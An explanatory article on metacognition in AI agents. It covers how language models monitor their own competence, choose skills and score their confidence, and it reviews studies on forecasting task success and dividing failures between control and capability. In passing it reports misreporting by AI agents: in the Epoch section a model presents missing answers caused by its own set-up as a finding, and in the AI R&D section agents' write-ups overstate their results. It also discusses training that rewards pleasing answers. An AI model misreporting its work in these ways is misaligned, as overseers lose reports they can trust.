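# Metacognition in AI agents: can language models judge their own competence and govern their choice of skills?

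## What metacognition means for an AI agent, and how it is measured

Metacognition is assessing one's own thinking or ability and using that assessment to guide what one does. A student uses it when she notices that irregular verbs give her more trouble than nouns and moves an hour of study from nouns to verbs. The American psychologist John Flavell named the subject in the 1970s, and psychologists have since developed many theories and measures of it in human memory, perception and learning. In about 2023, researchers began applying the concept to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Metacognition became a practical concern once these models began to work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. An agent has to keep deciding what to try, what help to get and when to stop. If it misjudges its own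 ability, it can fail at a task it could easily do, or put a great deal of effort into one it can't do.

### Two levels and the traffic between them

Most of the working vocabulary for metacognition goes back to *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a chapter on how people learn and recall. It divides mental processes into an object level, which does the work (memorising a word, recalling a date), and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information passes up from the object level and updates the model, for example by showing that a word has been learned. In control, information passes down and starts, continues or ends an action at the object level. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

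Either flow can exist without the other. A system with only control would have no information about how things are going, while one with only monitoring would have that information but be unable to change anything.

Nelson and Narens's main illustration is a student preparing for an examination. She sets a target level of mastery, studies an item, and judges how well she now knows it. If her judgement reaches the target, she stops. If it falls short, she allows more time, picks a strategy from what they called a "metacognitive library", and repeats the cycle. The library is a store of strategies with an estimate of how fast each one works on each kind of item. If she misjudges what she knows, she can stop too early or too late even when her stopping rule is sound. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and a colleague, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would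 recall it perfectly, but they overestimated how well they knew the items and recalled only 49% on the test.

Nelson and Narens also distinguished judgements about a response already given from judgements about one still to come. The second kind, in-advance confidence, is especially useful to an agent because declining a task or calling for help saves little once the attempt is over.

Besides these momentary judgements, people have lasting knowledge about their own minds. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual division of this knowledge into three kinds. Declarative knowledge is what someone knows about herself as a learner, procedural knowledge is how she applies a strategy, and conditional knowledge is when and why a strategy fits. For an agent, declarative knowledge might be that it often loses track in long spreadsheets, procedural knowledge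 might be how to split a spreadsheet into parts, and conditional knowledge might be that splitting helps only above a certain size. Choosing well from a large stock of procedures depends most on conditional knowledge, so *Know When to Trust the Skill* (Unlu, 2026) proposes attaching it to the procedures themselves, on cards with fields for when to apply a procedure, a preliminary test that takes little compute, and how far to trust the procedure's source.

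### "Second-order", and a loosely used word

Psychologists distinguish type 1 from type 2 tasks. In a type 1 task, a person judges something in the world, such as whether a light appeared on the left or the right. In a type 2 task, she judges how likely her own answer is to be correct. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a four-cell table that sorts answers by whether they were right and whether the person was confident. Every measure of this ability is computed from that table. A second-order judgement, in this sense, is about one's own answer, choice or ability. "This integral is hard" is a first-order judgement, while "I will probably get this integral wrong" is second-order. Because the two often coincide, it is easy to credit a system with self-knowledge when it has only learned to recognise hard problems.

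Unlu uses "metacognition" more broadly, arguing that agents lack "second-order metacognitive governance", a term that covers any layer that decides when an agent may rely on a stored procedure. Such a layer weighs self-confidence, the model's certainty in what it learned in training, against source-confidence, its trust in a procedure from outside. Self-confidence is also second-order in the psychologists' sense, whereas source-confidence is a judgement about a procedure someone else wrote. A layer that screens out bad procedures may well be useful, but its success would be poor evidence that the model knows its own limits.

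Liu and colleagues found no clear definition of "metacognition" for language models and no consensus on one; the word often means little more than a model rereading and revising its output. One group in their collection defines it as the ability to evaluate competence on the basis of internal representations. Lu and colleagues use "metacognitive confidence" to mean a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as the capacity to maintain performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change, and requires observable signs of the change. A model that estimated its competence accurately but never changed its strategy as a result could count as metacognitive under one of these definitions but not another. Researchers who agree on the facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether language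 models have metacognition.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, make no claim about whether a model truly monitors itself or only mimics people who do. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, counts any internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones as monitoring and does not require a separate second-order system. This functional reading is the useful one for agents, because an operator needs to know whether confidence predicts success but doesn't need to know where it comes from.

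### The agent, its harness and its skills

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. It describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code around the model. The harness assembles each prompt, passes the model's output to tools, tracks the state of the work, manages the agent's skills, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task ends.

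The two levels need not both sit inside the model, because the harness can also exercise control. It can end a run after fifty steps, or require an estimate of success before each attempt, and the agent as a whole then shows more restraint than the model would alone. An experiment on an agent's metacognition therefore always tests a particular combination of model and harness.

A skill is a stored document that sets out when a procedure applies and how to carry it out. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, formally defines a skill as s = (δ, π, ξ), where δ is the descriptor, a short account of what the skill is for; π is the execution policy, the instructions themselves; and ξ is an optional external tool. While a tool such as a calculator carries out one operation, a skill adds guidance on how to do a job, which may require several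 operations or only reasoning. In Li's scheme, the selector, the part of the system that picks a skill, uses the task so far and the descriptors but has no access to the instructions.

That restriction reflects how skills work in practice. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the full text of a large skill library would fill it. Agents therefore use progressive disclosure: they see only a skill's name and short description at first, and get the full text on request. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains this design using a PDF skill that the company wrote for its Claude models. (Anthropic made the skill format an open standard in December 2025.) Suppose a user asks an agent with this skill to fill in a form.

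At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any request. The model matches the request to the PDF skill's description and triggers the skill by running a command that reads its main file, SKILL.md. That file refers to forms.md, which has instructions only for forms, and the model opens that too. The agent then runs a short program from the skill's folder that extracts the form's fields, without reading either the program or the PDF into its context, and completes the user's form.

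The Agent Skills *Specification*, which currently defines the format, puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the main file. A library of 200 skills would therefore take up about 20,000 tokens at startup, while loading all the main files could take a million. But the agent may then have to decide whether it needs a procedure after seeing only a fiftieth of it, so the wording of the description matters a great deal. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. Its good example lists the operations and adds that the skill is for use when the user mentions PDFs, forms or document extraction.

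Even the good description contains no information about the agent reading it. According to Anthropic, Claude could already understand PDFs well but lacked ways to manipulate them, such as filling in a form. Yet a request to summarise a PDF matches the description as well as a request to fill one in. To load the right skill at the right time, an agent must therefore judge both whether the skill is relevant, which it can do by comparing the request with the description, and whether it would do worse without the skill, which is a second-order judgement about its own ability. A high score on a skill benchmark may reflect only the first judgement.

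### Scoring confidence: two agents and ten tasks

There are several ways to score an agent's predicted probabilities of success against its actual results on a set of tasks. An invented example shows how much these scores can differ. Agents A and B attempt the same ten tasks, and each solves five. Agent A states 90% confidence on every task. Agent B states 95% on the five tasks it solves and 85% on the five it fails.

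Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent solves 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the average actual success rate, so an agent that predicts 90% on average and achieves 50% is overconfident by 40 points.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks an agent will solve from those it will fail. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve plots the share of successes above it against the share of failures above it. The area equals the fraction of pairs, each made of one solved and one failed task, in which the solved task had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as one half. There are 25 such pairs here. Agent B was more confident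 in the solved task in all 25, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Agent A has 25 ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level expected by chance.

Suppose each success earns one dollar and each failure loses one. With a cut-off at 90%, agent B accepts only the five tasks it can solve and earns five dollars. Agent A earns nothing with any cut-off, because it must accept either all ten tasks or none.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
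|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 40 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Best possible earnings | $0 | $5 |

Agent B earns its five dollars only if someone chooses the right cut-off. At these stakes a task is worth attempting whenever the chance of success exceeds 50%, so if agent B took its own estimates literally, it would attempt all ten tasks and earn nothing, like agent A. Discrimination provides the information needed to choose tasks, and calibration lets the agent act on that information without help. Calibration is much easier to repair. Anyone who has seen a run of results can relabel B's 95% as 100% and its 85% as zero, and the new labels will work as long as the tasks stay similar. Relabelling A's 90% as 50% makes A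 perfectly calibrated but no better at choosing tasks.

Expected calibration error, the most common summary of calibration, can rank the two agents in the wrong order. It groups the tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. The result is 0.40 for agent A and 0.45 for agent B, which puts A ahead. Cacioli gives a starker example. One model reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Another reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong, with an accuracy of 80%. Its calibration error is worse, but only its confidence lets a user pick out the answers to trust. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), puts B ahead. But it combines calibration and discrimination with the difficulty of the tasks, as Fleming and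 Lau show by splitting it into those parts.

AUROC is also flawed because it rises with ability at the task itself. As a result, the same person will appear to have better self-knowledge on an easy test than on a hard one. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses at random, who cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones because the right ones are luck. Psychologists correct for the effect of task ability with metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′.

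The denominator, d′, measures performance in a two-choice task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of positive reviews that the subject labels positive, F is the share of negative reviews that the subject labels positive, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. With H at 84% and F at 16%, d′ is about 2. The numerator, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means the confidence ratings reflect only 70% of the evidence behind the answers.

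Servajean and Servajean computed the ratio for three 2025 models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508). The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", over at least 10,000 trials per task. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, which is respectable but short of the ideal. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral was more efficient at telling speech from writing than DeepSeek was at judging sentiment, but its AUROC was lower. A difference in AUROC between a strong model and a weak one, or between an easy benchmark and a hard one, may therefore have little to do with metacognition.

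The correction suits few of the tasks that agents do. An agent repairing a program does not choose between two answers, so there is no d′ to divide by. Cacioli shows that forcing open-ended questions into the formula drives the ratio towards 1, however good or bad the confidence signal is. Cacioli instead divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness. The result is the fraction of the uncertainty about success that confidence removes, which is 0 for agent A and 1 for agent B.

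Across four small open models and 224,000 trials on factual questions, this fraction varied almost twofold, from 0.151 to 0.300, and accuracy did not predict it. The fraction did predict how much a model gained by answering only the half of the questions it was more confident about. Llama-3-8B-Base rose from 47.8% correct to 74.0%, while Gemma-2 rose only from 62.7% to 80.1%. Four models are too few for a firm ranking, but AUROC put them in the same order, which is some reassurance about experiments that report only AUROC.

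Earlier versions of the same work reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli then discovered that the automatic grader had been marking correct answers wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, including 53% of one verbose model's correct answers. With better grading, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. All these scores compare a model's confidence with a grade for its answer, so they can't distinguish a grading error from an error in the model's self-knowledge.

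### Three ways to obtain the judgement

To compute these scores, researchers need the model's judgement of its own competence, which they obtain from self-reports, from choices with consequences, or from signals inside the model.

Self-report means asking the model to state its confidence as a number. This is easy to do and works with any model, including those available only through a chat window. Nelson and Narens had already urged caution about self-report in humans. They compared introspection to a telescope, an instrument that gives valid output but also has distortions that need to be charted. The main weakness with language models is that the number may only reflect a habit of speech. In an experiment by Dai that Cacioli cites, more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, which leaves little room to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

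Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from choices with consequences, without asking for a number. In opt-out experiments, for example, a model may pass a question on instead of answering it, and researchers use the pattern of passing as a measure of confidence. Servajean and Servajean varied the stakes with prompts that described one of the two possible answers as high-risk. GPT-5 moved away from the risky answer in every task, and the other two models did so in most conditions. But a choice depends on the model's appetite for risk and its reading of the rules as well as its estimate of success. A model that passes on everything may be ignorant of its abilities or merely cautious. Likewise, the shifts under risk show that stated stakes change what a model does, but not how well it can tell its weak answers from its strong ones.

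Internal signals come from the model's computation. The simplest is the average log-probability of the words in an answer, which measures how much probability the model assigned to the words it produced. A more elaborate signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict success from the model's internal activations. Some commercial models expose neither. Even where the signals are available, their meaning is uncertain. Cacioli describes log-probability as a measure of fluency, and a wrong answer can also be fluent. The main weakness is that information inside a model does not necessarily guide what the model does. Liu and colleagues cite a probe that improved an agent's decisions about when to use a tool, but note that the improvement came from outside intervention, not from the model's own judgement.

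## The claim that agents lack control rather than capability

If a model can hold information about its likely success without acting on it, an agent could fail at tasks well within its abilities because nothing directs it to use them. Unlu holds that the main obstacle is now this lack of second-order governance, "not a deficit in algorithmic capability or skill diversity". At full strength, the claim implies that neither a stronger model nor a larger skill library would help much without a better way to decide when to use them.

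Unlu points to audits of large skill collections, which found that indiscriminate access to skills can make agents worse, and to models that use a lot of computation to verify trivial statements. Both show that bad choices do harm. But calling control the "bottleneck" implies that bad choices limit agents more than inability does, and neither example compares the two. Unlu's own test, which used 150 items and a single model, measured whether the model picked the right kind of action, not whether an agent finished more work.

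Weaker versions of the claim are easier to defend. Poor control might cause a sizeable share of failures, but not most. Control might be the cheapest thing to improve next, since a better way of selecting skills costs far less than a better model. Or it might matter mainly in certain settings, such as large libraries full of similar descriptions. All three could be true even if most failures came from lack of ability.

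### Missing habits of thought

A broader argument for the claim is that people have many habits for managing their own thinking, while language models have fewer and worse ones. This would explain why models seem brilliant in some settings and wildly incompetent in others. One such habit is noticing that the total of a column of figures looks too high, and adding it up again only when that is worthwhile. With practice such habits become automatic and people stop noticing them, which may be why accounts of expertise seldom mention them.

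The text that models learn from also gives us reason to expect them to lack these habits. Every sentence of it reflects grammar and meaning, but less of it shows reasoning, and even less shows how people manage their reasoning, because few writers record when they gave up on an approach. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, could teach the missing habits. But if it mostly selects among habits that the model already has, it will be slow to build new ones.

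The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time thinking about strategy. As problems became less structured, the models used a narrower range of strategies when they should have used a wider one, and they often rechecked claims they had already verified. The models could produce the useful behaviours but didn't do so unprompted.

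That looks like a control failure, but another result from the study makes this less clear. When the researchers prompted models to use the kind of reasoning that worked best on a given type of problem, some improved substantially, but almost as often the prompt made performance worse, especially for weaker models. If the models had lacked only the habit of using an ability at the right moment, the prompts should have helped more reliably. The researchers did not try the prompts on DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model in the study, and agents have changed a great deal since.

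Critics reply that reinforcement learning already strengthens and weakens metacognitive habits, so enough of it should improve them as a by-product. The lack of these habits would then be temporary, ending as models become more capable. Critics also note that models already do advanced mathematics and science with much less metacognition than a person of similar ability would have, so its absence must hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. One proposed test is to train a model for capability while training it away from metacognitive habits, and see where its performance suffers.

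Another reply is that if training rewards answers that please people, a model may present a weak answer confidently even when it has good information that the answer is weak. In that case, better metacognition would improve code, which a machine can test, more than it would improve conversation.

### The rival account

On the rival account, most failures would still happen if the agent always chose the best skill, tool and stopping point, because it lacks a fact, gets a step wrong or can't tell a good result from a mediocre one. On this view, fixing those failures requires a more capable model.

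If agents mainly lack control, telling them the right choice should prevent most of their failures, and stronger models should keep making the same bad choices. If they mainly lack capability, telling them the right choice should help little, and newer models should fail less often even without an added governing layer.

### Dividing up the failures

Suppose an agent chooses its own skills from a library and solves 55 of 100 tasks. Experimenters then repeat the tasks, loading the right skill for each one, and the agent solves 80. The experimenters are acting as an oracle, an imaginary chooser that knows which skill works. The 25 failures that disappeared were control failures, because the agent could do those tasks once someone else chose the skill. The 20 that remained were capability failures. Control failures were therefore more than half of the original 45, but the agent would still fail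 one task in five with perfect skill selection.

In *SkillGate*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) came close to running this comparison. For each task, they offered a small model 16 skills: one written for the task and verified to solve it, five misleading lookalikes, and ten others from a public library. Among repeated attempts at the same task, those in which the model read the right skill succeeded 11.2 percentage points more often. But the model chose what to read, so a better initial grasp of the task might have led both to the right skill and to better work afterwards.

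Training the model to choose gives a second estimate. When Li and colleagues rewarded it separately for choosing the right skill and for completing the task, its success rate rose from 40.8% to 53.2%. The same amount of training with a reward only for completing the task raised it to 47.0%, so half of the 12.4-point gain came without a separate reward for choosing. Even the best version failed in 46.8% of trials, some after choosing the wrong skill and others after choosing the right one.

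Larger models open skills so often that failing to open one can explain few of their losses. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested recent models on three benchmarks, and the agents read a skill in at least 93% of episodes. On one benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, access to skills reduced the number of episodes in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna left the system in a wrong final state, but only from 1,052 to 930. Luna may have read an unhelpful skill before some of the remaining failures. But in each of the nine configurations tested on that benchmark, the agent did worse with skills than without on three to nine tasks, even though it had read the skill for each of those tasks.

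These last cases show that the invented example was wrong to assume that loading the right skill never does harm. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and routing. Skills written by experts helped on hard tasks but hurt on easier ones, and they turned more passes into failures than failures into passes. A true oracle must therefore be able to choose no skill. Suppose that loading the skill makes the agent fail five of the 55 tasks it had solved without it. The 80 successes then include 50 old ones and 30 new ones, and an oracle that could leave the skill out would solve 85. The experiment would then show 30 control failures and 15 capability failures.

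Luck can distort a task-by-task count in the other direction. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 50 on the first run, then solve about 25 of those on a second run even if nothing has changed. An experimenter could mistake those 25 for control failures. Repeated trials reduce the problem, which is why *Learning by Doing* counts a task as won only if the agent passes at least two of three trials with skills and at most one without.

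Recognising a relevant skill is itself an ability, so more repetition won't show what kind of mistake the 25 control failures were. If the agent failed to see that a skill's description applied to the task, a better search engine could correct the mistake without any self-knowledge. The mistake was second-order only if the agent wrongly judged that it could manage without the skill. Because Unlu's claim is about second-order governance, even a large share of control failures would not establish it.

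Agents must also decide how to apply a skill after loading it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. An oracle that only loads the right document would not prevent these failures, and the experimenters would count them as capability failures. But the agent went wrong in deciding how far to follow the skill, which is a control decision on an ordinary reading.

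Finally, the split depends on how well the agent carries out a task after choosing. The next table adds two invented agents that choose no better than the original but do everything else better.

| Agent | Solved when choosing for itself | Solved with the right skill loaded | Control failures | Capability failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 80 | 25 | 20 |
| Stronger, and seldom needs a skill | 78 | 88 | 10 | 12 |
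| Stronger, and gets more from the right skill | 60 | 95 | 35 | 5 |

A wrong choice of skill now does less harm to an agent that seldom needs one, so that agent has fewer control failures. Control seems to have become a worse problem for an agent that benefits more from the right skill, because it loses more by choosing wrongly. A change in the number of control failures between model generations is therefore weak evidence about whether the models have become better at choosing.

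### How current agents fail

General progress in AI agents has been fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR uses to track it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

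This fits the capability account, which predicts that agents will fail less as models improve. It is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that better models will help little until agents have better governance. But a task that takes a person 27 hours involves many decisions about what to try, what to check and when to start again. Models have become better either at making those decisions or at recovering from poor ones, and we can't tell which from a time horizon.

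Progress is slower where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even an oracle that always picked the best design could not have found a useful one. This is a capability failure, unless the models could have produced better designs by working differently.

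When current models do choose among skills, they often choose well. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, with stored skills selected either by a fixed rule or by the agent itself. Three models (Astra, Fable and Opus) succeeded more often on the first attempt when they selected their own skills, while a fourth, Sol, succeeded less often. In one case, first-attempt success rose from 87.5% to 97.5%. With their own selections, all four models eventually solved at least 97.5% of the tasks, so a poor choice mostly led to extra attempts. However, the number of skills changed along with their relevance, so the gains may not come from better matching alone.

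The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made what looks like a textbook monitoring error. It set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' capabilities.

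GPT-6 Astra could surely have raised the budget if it had traced the missing answers to its own set-up. This is plausibly a control failure, but confirming that would require rerunning the task with a prompt to check the set-up. A chart by Fable 5.1 fits the capability account better. The model had many examples of Epoch's style but still included too much information to communicate clearly, and it is hard to name a choice of skill or method that would have given it better design judgment. Greater capability has also closed one gap outright. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, so Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests.

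In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks therefore don't measure something that matters at work, which could be control, taste or knowledge of the job.

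Hong also reports that the models relied on their first attempts at research tasks. The control account predicts this kind of failure, in which an agent that could do better stops too soon. Finding out whether these models could have done better would require making them try again and grading the result. They also reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings, and these failures look more like limits of ability.

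The models' preference for their own output over better human work is harder to classify. It may be a second-order error, a bias in judging their own work, or the models may judge such work poorly whoever produced it. METR's results give some support to the second explanation, since Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that did not involve their own work. Hiding authorship would help to separate the two explanations, because it should reduce a bias towards familiar authorship but would not correct a general weakness in judging.

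*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that became, partly by accident, the nearest thing to an oracle experiment on open-ended research. Agents had to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their write-ups overstated the results, which may reflect poor monitoring or a learned habit of pleasing the reader. Two newer models already knew of the human method, so they started with the choice that the others had failed to find. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. They were also stronger models in general, so knowing the method may explain only part of the improvement.

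## Predicting success before, during and after a task

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), a language model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question. They showed that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly, as Kaddour, Patel and colleagues recount in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026).

Predicting success on an agent's task is harder than predicting whether a model can recall a fact. Repairing a program may take fifty steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. The forecast is also useless unless the agent acts on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on programming tasks that tested both the forecasts and the decisions based on them.

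### Forecasts before a single attempt

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each task and asked it to estimate, as a percentage, its chance of solving the task in one attempt. The prompt told the model not to start on the solution and warned that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. In a separate conversation, the model wrote the code, and automatic tests checked whether it worked. The experimenters switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it, because those models could otherwise have solved the task before giving their estimate.

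All the models, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated their success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but more capable models were not reliably better at it. Only the Claude models became less overconfident and better at distinguishing these tasks as their general capability rose, and most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

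Even the Claude trend may not reflect better self-knowledge. A model that solves more tasks but makes the same predictions becomes less overconfident, and AUROC also tends to rise with ability. The lack of a trend in the other two families is harder to explain away, and it counts against the hope that self-knowledge comes as a by-product of capability.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor. Barkan and colleagues offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks, one after another. For each, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined the task. An accepted task earned one dollar if the code passed every test and cost one dollar if it didn't. All earlier contracts, submissions and results stayed in the model's context, so it could learn from them.

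The experimenters built the contracts from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every tested model had failed, adjusting the lists slightly for two models released later. Nine contracts, each either solvable or unsolvable, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences. The experimenters used each sequence once and filled it with randomly drawn tasks, so exactly half of the contracts at each position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even, as would one that declined every contract. A model with perfect foresight would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

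By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned approximately nothing. Among the other models, the remaining Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average predicted chance of success fell to 50%, even after a run of contracts in which it could not do half of the tasks.

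The models that earned more had hardly become better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all. Its profits rose because it declined more, which can be seen from the formula for expected profit per contract:

profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose an agent receives 100 contracts, of which it could complete 50, and it earns one dollar for each success and loses one for each failure. With a low confidence cut-off, it accepts all 50 contracts it can complete and 45 it can't, and makes five dollars. With a higher cut-off, it accepts only 35 it can complete and 15 it can't. It gives up 15 dollars of earnings but avoids 30 dollars of penalties, so it makes 20 dollars, even though its confidence ranks the contracts in the same order.

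An agent that couldn't tell likely successes from likely failures would have earned no more by declining more tasks, so Sonnet 3.5 must have had useful information about its chances from the start. Its cut-off for accepting tasks was too low to make good use of that information. Experiencing failure corrected the cut-off but did not change the information.

It is less certain how much of this the models learned from experience. They were told in their instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more judicious afterwards. A model could have declined more contracts just by following that advice, without concluding anything from its results. GPT-4.1 is more informative because it barely changed despite having both the advice and the failures.

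### Sound decisions from inflated estimates

An agent could accept a bad contract because its estimate of success was too high, or because it ignored a sensible estimate. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model behaved as though it accepted contracts only when its estimate was above some threshold. A rational agent's threshold may depend on how much money it has, so they grouped the contracts by the model's running profit, w, and found the threshold p(w) that best fitted the decisions in each group. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of each model's decisions.

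The thresholds also indicate how much weight a model gives to losses. At its threshold, an agent gets the same expected utility from accepting as from declining:

p(w) × u(w + 1) + (1 − p(w)) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u(w) is the utility of having made w dollars. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one by one. Suppose a model that has made nothing so far accepts a contract only if it estimates more than an 80% chance of success. At that threshold, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. An agent that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50% and u(−1) = −1.

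By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, although most became less so after losing more than two dollars. Risk aversion explains why a modest fall in confidence had such a large effect. If a model's estimates cluster just above a high threshold, lowering them all by a few points puts the estimates for many contracts below it.

Caution also partly offset the overconfidence. A model told to maximise profit should have accepted every contract it thought it had more than a 50% chance of completing, if it trusted its own estimates. Because the estimates were so inflated, it would probably then have accepted more contracts and earned less. "Rational" here means consistent with some attitude to risk, even if that attitude doesn't strictly follow the instruction to maximise profit.

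The test of rationality is fairly lenient. A model that accepts almost every contract will fit some threshold almost perfectly, however it makes its decisions. The utility functions add little evidence of rationality, because the test only required them to rise with profit, and any thresholds between 0 and 1 produce a function that does. The close fit means more for models such as Sonnet 3.5, which came to decline about half of their contracts and seldom accepted one after estimating a low chance of success.

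Those models handled the control half of metacognition passably, but their monitoring was poor because they inflated their estimates. A better decision rule would have helped them little unless it corrected for that inflation. This gives some support to Unlu's claim that metacognition holds agents back, but the fault lies in monitoring, while the word "governance" suggests control.

Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that models often fail to use monitoring signals to control their behaviour. This is compatible with the more favourable result of the contract experiment, because the prompt there required an estimate and a decision in the same line of text, so the harness had already connected the two. An agent doing ordinary work has no such prompt and may never form an estimate to act on.

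### Confidence after every tool call

The third experiment used longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Barkan and colleagues allowed 70 tool calls per task, which was rarely a constraint. After each call, they asked the agent to estimate its chance of eventual success, and they asked once more after it submitted its work. They instructed the agent to prioritize accurate estimates over solving the task.

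Only four of the ten models gave final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their first estimates did. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first, then fell below its starting point. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which opened a gap between successes and failures. But it also climbed, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and this closed the gap again. If an operator told such an agent to stop when its confidence dropped, the drop might never come. The best time to ask the agent how confident it is would be a few steps in. Several Sonnet models recovered some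 discrimination when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. This suggests that the results of the first two experiments do not depend on hidden reasoning being switched off.

### A second agent as the judge

Kaddour and colleagues studied newer models on harder tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines across four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance that the first would succeed. Before the attempt, the second agent could read the task and the project's code. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch (the changes to the code), but it could not run the tests at either stage.

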